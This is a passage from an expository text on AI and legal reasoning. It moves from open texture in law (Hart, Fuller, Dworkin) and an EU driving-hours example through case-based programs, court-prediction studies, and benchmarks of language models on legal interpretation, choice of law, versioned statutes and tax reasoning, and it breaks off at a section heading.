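Even when all the facts are known, it can be unclear whether a plan is lawful, because words in the law can have open texture. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced this term in 1945. He argued that no definition of an everyday word can rule out every possible doubt about what the word covers. For example, if an animal looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, no existing definition would settle whether it was a cat.

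The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His 1958 example was a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car belongs to the settled core of the word "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars belong to what Hart called the penumbra, where competent speakers can disagree. Hart thought the existing law gives no single answer in these cases, so a judge has to choose.

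Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined veterans who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban covers it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule was meant to keep out the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

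Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, denied that the law leaves a case open when its words do not settle it. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin took this to show that law includes principles as well as rules. In almost every hard case, he argued, one answer fits those principles best, even if lawyers never agree on what it is.

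If Hart is right, an AI system should sometimes report that the law does not yet contain an answer. If Fuller is right, the system must take account of each rule's purpose, even when the words look clear. On Dworkin's view, the law already contains an answer, and "unsettled" means only that the system has not found it. Finding it would require weighing the principles of a whole legal system, which nobody has formalised. For someone checking a plan, Hart and Dworkin differ less than they seem to, because on either view the system still has to estimate how a court would rule.

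### A suitable stopping place

The EU driving rules contain an open-textured exception. Article 12 of the Regulation lets a driver exceed the limits to reach a "suitable stopping place", as far as necessary for the safety of people, the vehicle or its load, provided this does not endanger road safety. The driver must write down the reason by hand, on arrival at the latest.

Suppose the haulage firm's driver has a ten-hour driving day, and an accident has slowed the traffic. After nine hours and fifty minutes at the wheel, the driver pulls into a parking area and finds it full. An unlit lay-by is five minutes ahead, and a guarded truck park is 25 minutes ahead. The truck is full of televisions. Going on to the truck park will bring the driving time to ten hours and fifteen minutes.

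The truck park is clearly suitable and the hard shoulder of a motorway clearly is not, but the lay-by is in the penumbra. If it counts as suitable, the extra twenty minutes of driving were unnecessary and the driver has broken the law. Appealing to purpose does not settle the matter, because the exception is meant to protect the load, while the ten-hour limit is meant to protect other people from a tired driver.

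In 1995 the European Court of Justice held that drivers cannot rely on the same exception in the previous regulation for reasons known before the journey began. The firm therefore cannot build the exception into its schedule. But if its software had forecast before the trip a 30 percent chance that the parking area would be full, it is unclear whether the firm "knew" the reason in advance. On a strict reading, better forecasting would make the exception harder to use.

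### Easy questions and hard ones

Anne Gardner of Stanford wrote one of the first programs designed to notice open texture, and described it in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987). The program dealt with how an offer and an acceptance form a contract. Its test problem was an exam question in which two companies exchange telegrams about a carload of salt.

To decide whether a message counted as an offer, for example, the program first looked for an answer in rules about ordinary usage, then compared the message with stored examples from past cases. If it had an answer and no example supported a different one, it treated the question as easy. If the examples supported different answers, or the legal rules competed, it treated the question as hard and worked out the consequences of each answer separately.

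This is the right sort of output for a legality check because it shows where the doubt lies. But the method depends on which examples someone has stored. If they include only cars and trucks, the program will treat the war memorial as an easy case.

### Comparing cases by their factors

Lawyers usually argue about a hard question by comparing it with decided cases. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built a program called HYPO in the 1980s to do this for American trade-secret law. It described each case by features that favour one side or the other, such as whether the company had disclosed its secret to outsiders. Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO in the 1990s to teach law students. It simplified these features into 26 factors that are either present or absent.

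The method also works for the driver. The two precedents below are invented:

| | For the driver | Against the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | sudden road closure; nearest parking full | drove past an earlier free space | driver won |
| Case 2 | nearest parking full | usual Friday congestion; over an hour late | driver lost |

Suppose first that a new case has a sudden closure and full parking, with nothing against the driver. It has everything that helped the driver in Case 1, without the free space that counted against the driver there. The new case is therefore stronger than one the driver won, so consistency requires the same result, and we can reach it by comparing the cases without defining "suitable".

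Now suppose the driver also arrives over an hour late. The driver cites Case 1, which shares the closure and the full parking. The inspector replies that the driver in Case 1 was not so late, and cites Case 2, which shares the full parking and the long delay. The driver answers that the congestion in Case 2 was predictable and that there was no sudden closure. HYPO generated arguments in this three-step pattern. Each precedent shares something with the new case that the other does not, so both sides have good arguments and the comparison does not settle the case.

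CATO could do a little more because it grouped factors under more general issues. Passing a free space and arriving very late both suggest that the driver drove further than necessary. The driver can therefore play down the difference from Case 1, where the driver won despite a similar sign of unnecessary driving.

Programs of this kind can also predict how cases will be decided. In 2003 Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley reported that one such program was right in about nine out of ten trade-secret cases. However, people had first read each judgment and marked which factors were present, and the two sides in a case often dispute this.

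### Predicting courts

Other researchers study statistical patterns in what courts do rather than legal arguments. Before the US Supreme Court's 2002–03 term, a group of political scientists and law professors set up a contest between a statistical model and 83 legal experts to predict the Court's decisions. The model used only six facts about each case, including which lower court it came from, its area of law and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. In results published in 2004, the model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 75 percent of cases, and the experts in 59 percent. The two were about equal at predicting individual justices' votes, but the model did better on the justices in the ideological middle, who often decided the outcome.

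Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a more general model in 2017. It predicted about 28,000 of the Court's decisions, spanning two centuries, using only information available before each one. It was right about 70 percent of the time, but over the last century of the data it beat a simple guessing rule by only about five percentage points. Simple guesses do well because in modern times the Court has reversed most of the decisions it reviews.

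Both projects made real predictions, unlike most later work. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. Many of the others gave their models text from the final judgment, which a judge writes after deciding who wins. If that text says a worker "failed to establish" a complaint, the model can identify the loser with hardly any knowledge of law.

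Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this matters. They took 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, such as claims of unfair dismissal, and had models predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other outcome. The models saw a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the judgment. The researchers scored them from 0 to 100 in a way that gives the three outcomes equal weight:

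| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model (DeepSeek), no examples | 47 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |
| Language model, five examples | 54 |
| Simple model using only 200 suspect phrases | 56.1 |
| The same type of model, without those phrases | 61.6 |
| The same type of model, all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |

A model given only the 200 phrases most likely to reveal the outcome beat the PhD students. But a model trained without those phrases did almost as well as one that had them. Watson and colleagues therefore conclude that judgments are still usable as data after careful auditing.

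That conclusion may be too optimistic. A language model picked out the suspect phrases, and in a blind check of 30 phrases it agreed with a law professor on only 53 percent. One of its suspect phrases was "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a type of claim and does not reveal the outcome. Other phrases that do reveal it probably remained in the data. Removing phrases also cannot undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention. A model's performance fell when Medvedeva and colleagues gave it documents written before rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, although those documents may also have lacked relevant information.

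A legality check takes place before any dispute arises, whereas a model trained on judgments learns from an unusual selection of disputes. Most disputes never reach judgment, partly because people tend to settle when the outcome is obvious. The model's accuracy on judged cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it would assess a haulage firm's ordinary plans.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

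Language models can read a rule that no court has ever applied. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether they handle Fuller's problem as people do. The study used four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park and a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A guide dog breaks the letter of the restaurant's rule but not its purpose, and a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. The researchers asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule.

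Both letter and purpose influenced the people and all four models. Because the models might have remembered published experiments, the researchers also wrote new versions of the stories that had not been online when the models were trained, and the results held. Unexpectedly, people gave the letter slightly less weight in the new stories, and so did every model. In a second experiment with four newer, smaller models, the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the scale. The models' average ratings still matched people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match.

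Another test gave more mixed results. People who have to answer within four seconds rely more on a law's purpose than people who have to wait before answering. A time limit in the prompt does not change how long a model computes, so it should not affect the answers of a model that has mastered the concept. It did not affect the answers of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash gave purpose more weight under the time limit, as people do, which suggests some imitation.

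These experiments weaken the old objection that machines can apply only a rule's literal wording. They do not show that models can identify a rule's purpose, because every story stated that purpose in a sentence. Real laws often have several purposes, as in the case of the lay-by. The experiments also measured agreement with the public, and a court might well rule differently.

### What ordinary people would understand

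American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, heard a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked language models what the word ordinarily means and reported their answers, although the court decided the case on another point. He argued that models can help show how people use words because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. The law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel had already made a similar argument for using models to interpret contracts.

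Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged. They worded the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and "do you disagree" that he is covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's answer on whether the insurance applied changed with the wording. A lawyer could therefore keep rephrasing the question until the model gave the answer that suited the client.

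This figure makes the models look worse than some of them were. Several were very small, and three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings were also confusing, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered, and the people in the original survey saw only one wording. But even with its best wording, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority's view in only 83 percent of disputes, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 percent.

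Hoffman and Arbel reply to such criticism that models only have to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, and that judges can also pick whichever dictionary supports the reading they want. That is a fair point about judges, but a legality check has to give the same answer however someone phrases the plan. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basics, so their results do not show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

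Newer research deals with the word "reasonable", which occurs in almost every area of law. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable quantity in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less. For example, most models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice.

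On some questions the models were more favourable to governments and companies than people were. The median person thought that the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. For clauses that stop former employees from working for a competitor, the median was 6 months for people and 12 months for models. Patel and colleagues see a possible bias, but the models may instead have been recalling actual law. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a deportation order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that recalls the law in this way is a poor substitute for a jury but may be a better guide to whether a plan is lawful. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the models had to answer with only a number.

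### When judges disagree

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as had law students in the same experiment, and changing the prompt did not make it behave more like the judges.

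A later comparison used a road accident case in which Klerman and Spamann (2024) had asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied. About 77 percent of the judges followed the law when it was a clear rule, but fewer than half did when it was a vaguer standard, although what counts as following a standard is debatable. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

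Posner does not think that applying rules rigidly makes models better judges. Law students do the same, he pointed out, and few people would want students on the bench. He suspects that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

The model may still be the better guide to what the law requires, but predicting a real court means predicting its judges, including their mistakes and sympathies. A system that applied the clear rule perfectly would have predicted the judges in the accident case only about 77 percent of the time. If the remaining variation depends on which judge hears the case, no predictor can do much better, because the judge isn't known when the plan is made. It has been a crime in France since 2019 to analyse or predict the behaviour of named judges.

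The philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi raises a different objection to machine judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Afrouzi argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would not be a valid judgment, because it would come from correlations in legal texts and not from the reasons that justify the decision. This objection has less force against a legality check, because a firm that wants to avoid breaking the law needs a warning, and a court can still supply the reasons if there is a dispute.

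### Putting a number on the doubt

If seven judges in ten would acquit the driver who went on to the truck park, the best possible yes-or-no prediction is wrong 30 percent of the time. A system can still give an accurate probability. Its forecasts are *calibrated* if, among all the plans that it gives a 30 percent chance of being held unlawful, courts would hold about 30 percent unlawful.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a conviction as 1 and an acquittal as 0. Lower scores are better. If three in ten cases end in conviction, a system that is certain of acquittal scores 0 seven times and 1 three times, for an average of 0.30. A system that puts the chance of conviction at 30 percent averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating the uncertainty gives the better score and is also useful to the firm, which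 will probably take another route if it has a 2 percent risk and costs an extra ten euros.

Forecasts have to be calibrated, but they also have to separate risky plans from safe ones. If courts hold 30 percent of disputed overruns unlawful, a system that answers "30 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between plans. Checking whether a system can tell risky plans from safe ones takes many decided cases, which a new law does not have.

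The probability that a language model assigns to its own answer is a poor substitute. In one insurance dispute that Purushothama and colleagues used, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that the policy covered the damage, but only 17 percent of people agreed.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) proposes measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much readers disagree. A varied group of people judges whether the rule permits a particular act. If a share *x* of them say yes, the rule's ambiguity for that act is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when nine in ten do, and 1 when the group splits evenly. Averaging over many acts gives a score for the rule. To save money, language models playing different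 people can replace the human readers. In a test on university speech policies, their scores correlated substantially with those from real people.

But simulated readers may agree with each other more than real ones do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On some answers, one examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that minority reading. A unanimous panel of models is therefore weak evidence that judges would be unanimous about the lay-by.

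Models can also hide doubt by giving a single confident answer to a question that has several legitimate ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse. In one of its examples, a new state law prohibited library books containing "sex acts", and a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT in 2023 to find them. ChatGPT's answers determined what the phrase covered, and no one had to defend that choice.

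A good check on the driver's plan would separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the law, because the remedies differ. If there is a 30 percent chance that the parking area will be full, a phone call might solve the problem. But no further information about the road will settle whether a court would accept the drive to the truck park in that case, and the firm may want a lawyer's opinion. The firm could also reserve a space at a truck park within nine hours' drive, and then it probably wouldn't need to know what "suitable" means.

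## Which jurisdiction's law applies, and in which version?

Suppose the haulage firm is in Poland and accepts a load for Istanbul. Its truck will cross Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria on the way to Turkey, so the laws of six countries could matter. A system checking whether the trip is legal has to work out separately which courts could hear a dispute about it, which country's law those courts would apply, and which states apply their own law to what people do abroad, because the answers can differ.

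### Courts, contracts and inspectors

Suppose the truck breaks down in Hungary and the firm refuses to pay the garage that repairs it. *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as Brussels I, determines which courts have jurisdiction to hear the case. The garage can sue in Poland, where the firm is domiciled, or in Hungary, where the garage did the work.

Another EU regulation, Rome I, covers choice of law, the rules that decide which country's law governs a matter. Unless the firm and the garage chose a law in their contract, a contract for services normally falls under the law of the country where the provider has its habitual residence, which here is Hungary. A Polish court could therefore hear the case but would have to apply Hungarian law.

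Neither regulation determines which driving limits apply, because both cover only civil and commercial matters. The firm cannot escape the limits by writing Swiss law into its contracts. Whether they apply depends on the scope of each state's public law, and Regulation 561 applies broadly. If a German inspector discovers from the tachograph that a driver exceeded the limits in Hungary, Germany can impose the fine unless another country already has.

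The trip to Istanbul falls under different limits. When a journey goes partly outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, a 1970 treaty known as the AETR replaces the Regulation. If the truck is registered in an EU country or one that has joined the treaty, the AETR applies to the whole journey, including the first hours in Poland, so the law that governs Monday's driving can depend on Friday's destination.

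The AETR has the same main driving limits as the Regulation, but its exceptions can differ. Since August 2020 the Regulation has let drivers exceed the daily and weekly limits by up to an hour, in exceptional circumstances, to get home for their weekly rest. The AETR did not change at the same time, because amending it also involves countries outside the EU. Software that contained only the Regulation could wrongly approve ten hours and forty minutes of driving at the end of the journey back from Istanbul. The firm also can't count hours separately under the two sets of rules, because hours driven in Turkey still count toward the Regulation's weekly total.

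It is harder to say where an AI agent acts. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list several places whose law might be relevant, including the locations of the servers, the developer, the user and the people the agent's actions affect. They suggest giving agents location data and up-to-date databases of each jurisdiction's law, and testing whether agents can identify the right jurisdiction.

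The location of the servers is not enough to determine which country's law applies. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. The auctions were lawful in the United States, but the court applied French law because the harm occurred in France.

### Legal systems as modules

Within one legal system, a program can settle conflicts by ranking the rules, but neither Italian nor English law outranks the other. Private international law, the field that covers jurisdiction and choice of law, avoids the problem by selecting one country's law and setting the other's aside. Dung and Sartor (2011), in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, turned this into a program structure. Each country's law is a set of modules, and a rule in one module can call another to get an answer. For an Italian court, the main rule looks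 like this in simplified notation:

```
decision(Case, Court, Outcome) if
    call(jurisdiction(italy), has_jurisdiction(italy)) and
    call(competence(italy), is_competent(Court)) and
    call(choice_of_law(italy), applicable_law(Country)) and
    call(substantive_law(Country), Outcome)
```

The third call fills in the variable *Country*, so the last call can go to a foreign module. In one of their examples, a British company sells software to an Italian company that does not pay in full. The contract sets compensation of €20,000, which is excessive, and does not specify which law governs. The program proceeds as follows:

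1. Italy has jurisdiction because the buyer has its domicile there.
2. The court in Bologna is competent because it covers the buyer's address.
3. Italy's choice-of-law module calls a module for the Rome Convention, the predecessor of Rome I, which selects the seller's law.
4. The British module makes the buyer pay the full €20,000.

Under Italian law the judge could have reduced the sum. The British module simplifies the law, since English courts can also refuse to enforce a clause that amounts to a penalty.

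The Rome Convention allowed a court to depart from the seller's law if the contract was more closely connected with another country. English courts did this fairly readily, whereas courts in continental Europe did it only if the link to the seller's country was insignificant. Dung and Sartor gave each interpretation its own module and had the program return both results. Returning both uses the bolder of Dung's two methods for handling arguments that attack each other, and it suits a legality check because a firm needs to know that courts might disagree. In 2009 the European Court of Justice adopted the more flexible interpretation, and a programmer could then have removed the other module without changing the rest.

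The logic leaves out some complications, such as courts that refuse to apply a foreign law because it violates their own country's fundamental principles. It also omits chains of references, in which one country's rules point to a second country, whose rules point to a third. Later work built on the approach. *Computing Private International Law* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues) provides a broader framework with efficient algorithms, and *Arg-tuProlog* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues) presents a software tool.

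People still have to enter the facts and each country's law. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, expect AI systems to find the relevant regulations more easily than they apply terms like "habitual residence", which leave judges some discretion. They base this on an analysis of what judges must do and did not test any models.

Unlike a court, a planner does not know in which country a dispute will be heard, so a check should start from every court that could hear the case. Two possible courts and two interpretations of the choice-of-law rule may produce four answers. The firm should pay most attention to the worst of them, because the other side will probably sue wherever the law favours it.

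### When obeying one state means disobeying another

A firm can sometimes obey two states' laws even when they impose different duties. Suppose one state requires a haulage firm to keep its tachograph data for at least one year and another requires at least two. Keeping the data for two years satisfies both. Yahoo could also obey both countries' laws, because American law allowed the auctions but did not require them.

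More generally, if every plan that is lawful in one state is also lawful in the other, the first state's law is stricter, and obeying it is enough. If only some are, the firm must choose a plan that is lawful in both. If none are, the duties contradict each other, as they would if the second state required the firm to *delete* the data within six months.

Standard deontic logic treats a duty to disclose something and a duty not to disclose it as a contradiction. A program can avoid the contradiction by labelling each duty with the jurisdiction that imposes it, for example by recording that American law requires a disclosure and Cayman law forbids it.

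The Bank of Nova Scotia faced this conflict in 1983. A grand jury in Florida ordered the bank, which is Canadian but had an office in Miami, to hand over records from its branch in the Cayman Islands. Under Cayman law it was a crime to disclose such records without authorisation. An American judge fined the bank $25,000 a day for failing to produce them, and the total reached $1,825,000. A federal appeals court upheld the fine in 1984. For a bank in this position, a useful check would produce something like this:

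| Option | American law | Cayman law |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the records | lawful | crime |
| Withhold the records | contempt of court | lawful |
| Get authorisation in the Cayman Islands first | lawful if it arrives in time | lawful |

Answering "unlawful" for each of the first two options would be correct but would not help the bank choose. The check should identify the duty each option breaks, which state imposes it and how severe the penalty is likely to be. It should also look for steps that could remove the conflict, such as asking for authorisation or more time. If nothing works, it should report that no option is lawful everywhere, at which point deciding which law to break, if any, is no longer a question about legality.

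A French law of 1980 makes it a crime to supply business information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through channels such as the Hague Evidence Convention, under which courts request evidence from each other. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order disclosure without using the Convention. In 2007, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information informally for a case in California. A company may still be able to comply with both countries' laws if the American court agrees to use the Convention.

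An earlier check might have avoided the conflict. Once a bank has an office in Miami and secret records in the Cayman Islands, it may have no lawful option if an American court asks for those records.

### The same facts in China, California and Germany

The AI models in Posner's road-accident experiment applied choice-of-law rules without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School, but the experiment covered only one case. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep three legal systems apart across 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. If a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, for example, the contract's validity in China may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's approval.

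The test has 6,149 questions of three types. Some name one jurisdiction and ask for the right conclusion. Others ask the model to pick the option that gives the right combination of conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the hardest type, the model gets a pool of conclusions and must match each jurisdiction to its own. The percentages of correct answers for four leading models were:

| | One jurisdiction | Right combination | Matching all three |
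|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often know the possible conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal system. This may explain some of the errors, but GPT-5.6's results suggest another cause. A model that only confused China with Germany would still get California right. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly about half of the time and all three 44 percent of the time, so on most questions it got everything right or nearly everything wrong.

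The low scores are also puzzling because of how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources, and legal reviewers then checked it. It would be odd if the successors of two of those models had lost the ability to answer more than half of the matching questions. The newer models may have had trouble with the instructions or the answer format.

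The same selection probably made the single-jurisdiction questions easier than real ones, because it removed any question on which the three models disagreed. Still, the results suggest the precaution of asking about one jurisdiction at a time and having an ordinary program combine the answers.

The four models were worse at citing the right sources than at reaching the right conclusions. Even with one jurisdiction named, they scored only 46 to 61 out of 100 on citations, so a lawyer checking their answers would often have to search again. Training small models on similar questions improved their citations considerably, and some came close to or outperformed the much larger models. A narrow system may therefore be competitive on this bounded task.

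### Fifty states and one question

Someone who wants to operate throughout the United States may need to know which states have a certain rule. The US Department of Labor publishes a state-by-state survey of unemployment insurance law, which takes a team of its lawyers more than six months to compile. Researchers at Stanford turned the survey into LaborBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about individual states' laws.

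Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used 1,647 of these questions to compare three AI research tools. Two were commercial products from Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third, STARA, came from an academic project that included some of the same researchers. STARA divides a state's code into provisions and adds the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on. It then filters them by keyword, and a language model judges which of the remaining provisions are relevant. The results, in percent, were:

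| | Correct answers | Existing rules found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 91 | 50 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 29 | 69 |
| STARA | 83 | 87 | 76 |
| STARA, after corrections | 92 | 89 | 94 |

The commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI often mistook a provision on a related topic for the one in question, such as a power to deduct child support for a power to recover food stamp debts. It accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut the explanations accompanying the questions. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed.

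The corrections were needed because the official survey had omitted some laws. It listed ten states that let unemployed people start a business while still receiving benefits. STARA found nine of those states and five more that the officials had missed. In total, 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives turned out to be correct.

The researchers fully rechecked only STARA's disagreements with the survey, so the commercial tools have no figure comparable to its 92 percent. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also right. The researchers did not recheck the answers on which STARA and the officials agreed. Both may have missed the same rules, so STARA's true figure could be somewhat lower than 92 percent.

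STARA made some of its remaining mistakes because the keyword filter discarded provisions with unusual wording before the language model could read them. It made others because some states had put the rule in regulations, which STARA did not search. In other cases it found a real provision that no longer applied. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a method of calculating benefits that covers only claims from before October 2000, and STARA gave it as Michigan's method. The question had not specified whether such provisions should count.

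### Old law, new law

Even a law's official name may not identify its text. *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* now refers to two laws, because the United Kingdom kept a copy when it left the EU and maintains it separately. Each version also changes over time. In September 2020, a driver who exceeded the daily driving limit by half an hour to get home after an exceptional delay could rely on an exception that did not yet apply in July.

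Courts usually decide a dispute under the law in force when the relevant events happened, even if they hear it years later. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models follow this principle in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026). China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied.

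The score is the number of provisions cited by both the model and the court, in the same version, divided by the number cited by either. If the court cited four provisions and the model three, with two in common, the score is 2/5, or 40 percent. All nine models scored above 70 percent when the new law governed and below 25 percent when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute applied.

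Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause of these errors. In separate quizzes, the models correctly identified whether a text came from the Civil Code or an older statute at least 88 percent of the time, and they answered questions about the rules for choosing between them correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Longer reasoning rarely helped much, but a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law was retroactive often did. The reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13 to 50 percent and GPT-5.4's from 20 to 47 percent, with both at medium reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 14 percent even with the reminder.

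Huang and colleagues infer that the models choose the newer law by habit, without checking whether it applies. This is plausible, but they measured the reminder's effect on old-law cases, where a model would also improve if it just became more likely to cite old statutes. A fairer test would use the reminder on both kinds of case and check whether scores on new-law cases fell.

A rule engine can store the start and end dates of each version of a law and select the version in force on any given date. Deciding which date matters is harder. If a company plans to sue to enforce a guarantee from 2016, the law as it stood in 2016 may govern the guarantee even though the lawsuit would be new.

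Most plans concern future actions, so a preference for newer law should do less harm in a legality check than in an old lawsuit. A planner may need a version that is not yet in force. In June 2026, for example, a firm planning to send a van abroad in July had to check whether the driving limits would cover it by then. A model trained before an amendment passed has to look up the law to take the amendment into account, and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

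## How well do language models reason about law?

Most of the models that wrongly applied China's Civil Code to older events knew the rule for choosing between the old law and the new. Knowing a law and applying it are different abilities. One way to test whether a model can apply a law is to include the law's text with the question. SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, has done this for American tax law since 2020.

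### Tax bills for invented people

The SARA test consists of nine sections of the federal tax code and 376 short invented cases. Of these cases, 276 come with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a section applies to someone, and the other 100 with a question about how much tax a person owes. Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who created the test, edited the sections to make them unambiguous and independent of other laws. They also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and a Prolog program using these translations gets every answer right.

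Language models of 2020, such as BERT, did poorly on the test, according to *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025). Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues gave the same test to twelve later models in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026). GPT-4o, from 2024, calculated the exact tax in 10 percent of cases, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, in 82 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the yes-or-no questions, at 95 percent.

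Some of this may be memory, because SARA has been online for years. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked each model to pick out the original text of a case from among reworded versions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect recognition, GPT-4o scored between 24 and 29, and Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90. A strong model might just be choosing the version that sounds most natural, but the researchers also ran a more direct test, changing the figures in the cases, the law or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that involve calculation. In the last row, GPT-5 only translated each case into logic, and a program then applied the hand-written Prolog rules.

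| | Original | New figures in the case | New figures in the law | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-5 with Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorisation had substantially inflated the models' scores. It probably contributed, but GPT-4.1 oddly beat GPT-5 on these questions when both changes were made, although it computed the exact tax in only 32 percent of the altered tax cases and GPT-5 did so in 74 percent. The nine models that scored between 95 and 99 on the original questions also all fell to between 83 and 86 after a single change. Such a uniform drop could mean that the key has wrong answers for some of the new questions. The researchers produced the key by running the Prolog rules, so the system in the last row would reproduce any mistake in those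 rules and be marked correct.

When the models had to compute the tax themselves, the changes did less damage. GPT-5 fell from 80 percent to between 74 and 77.

### LegalBench and law-school examinations

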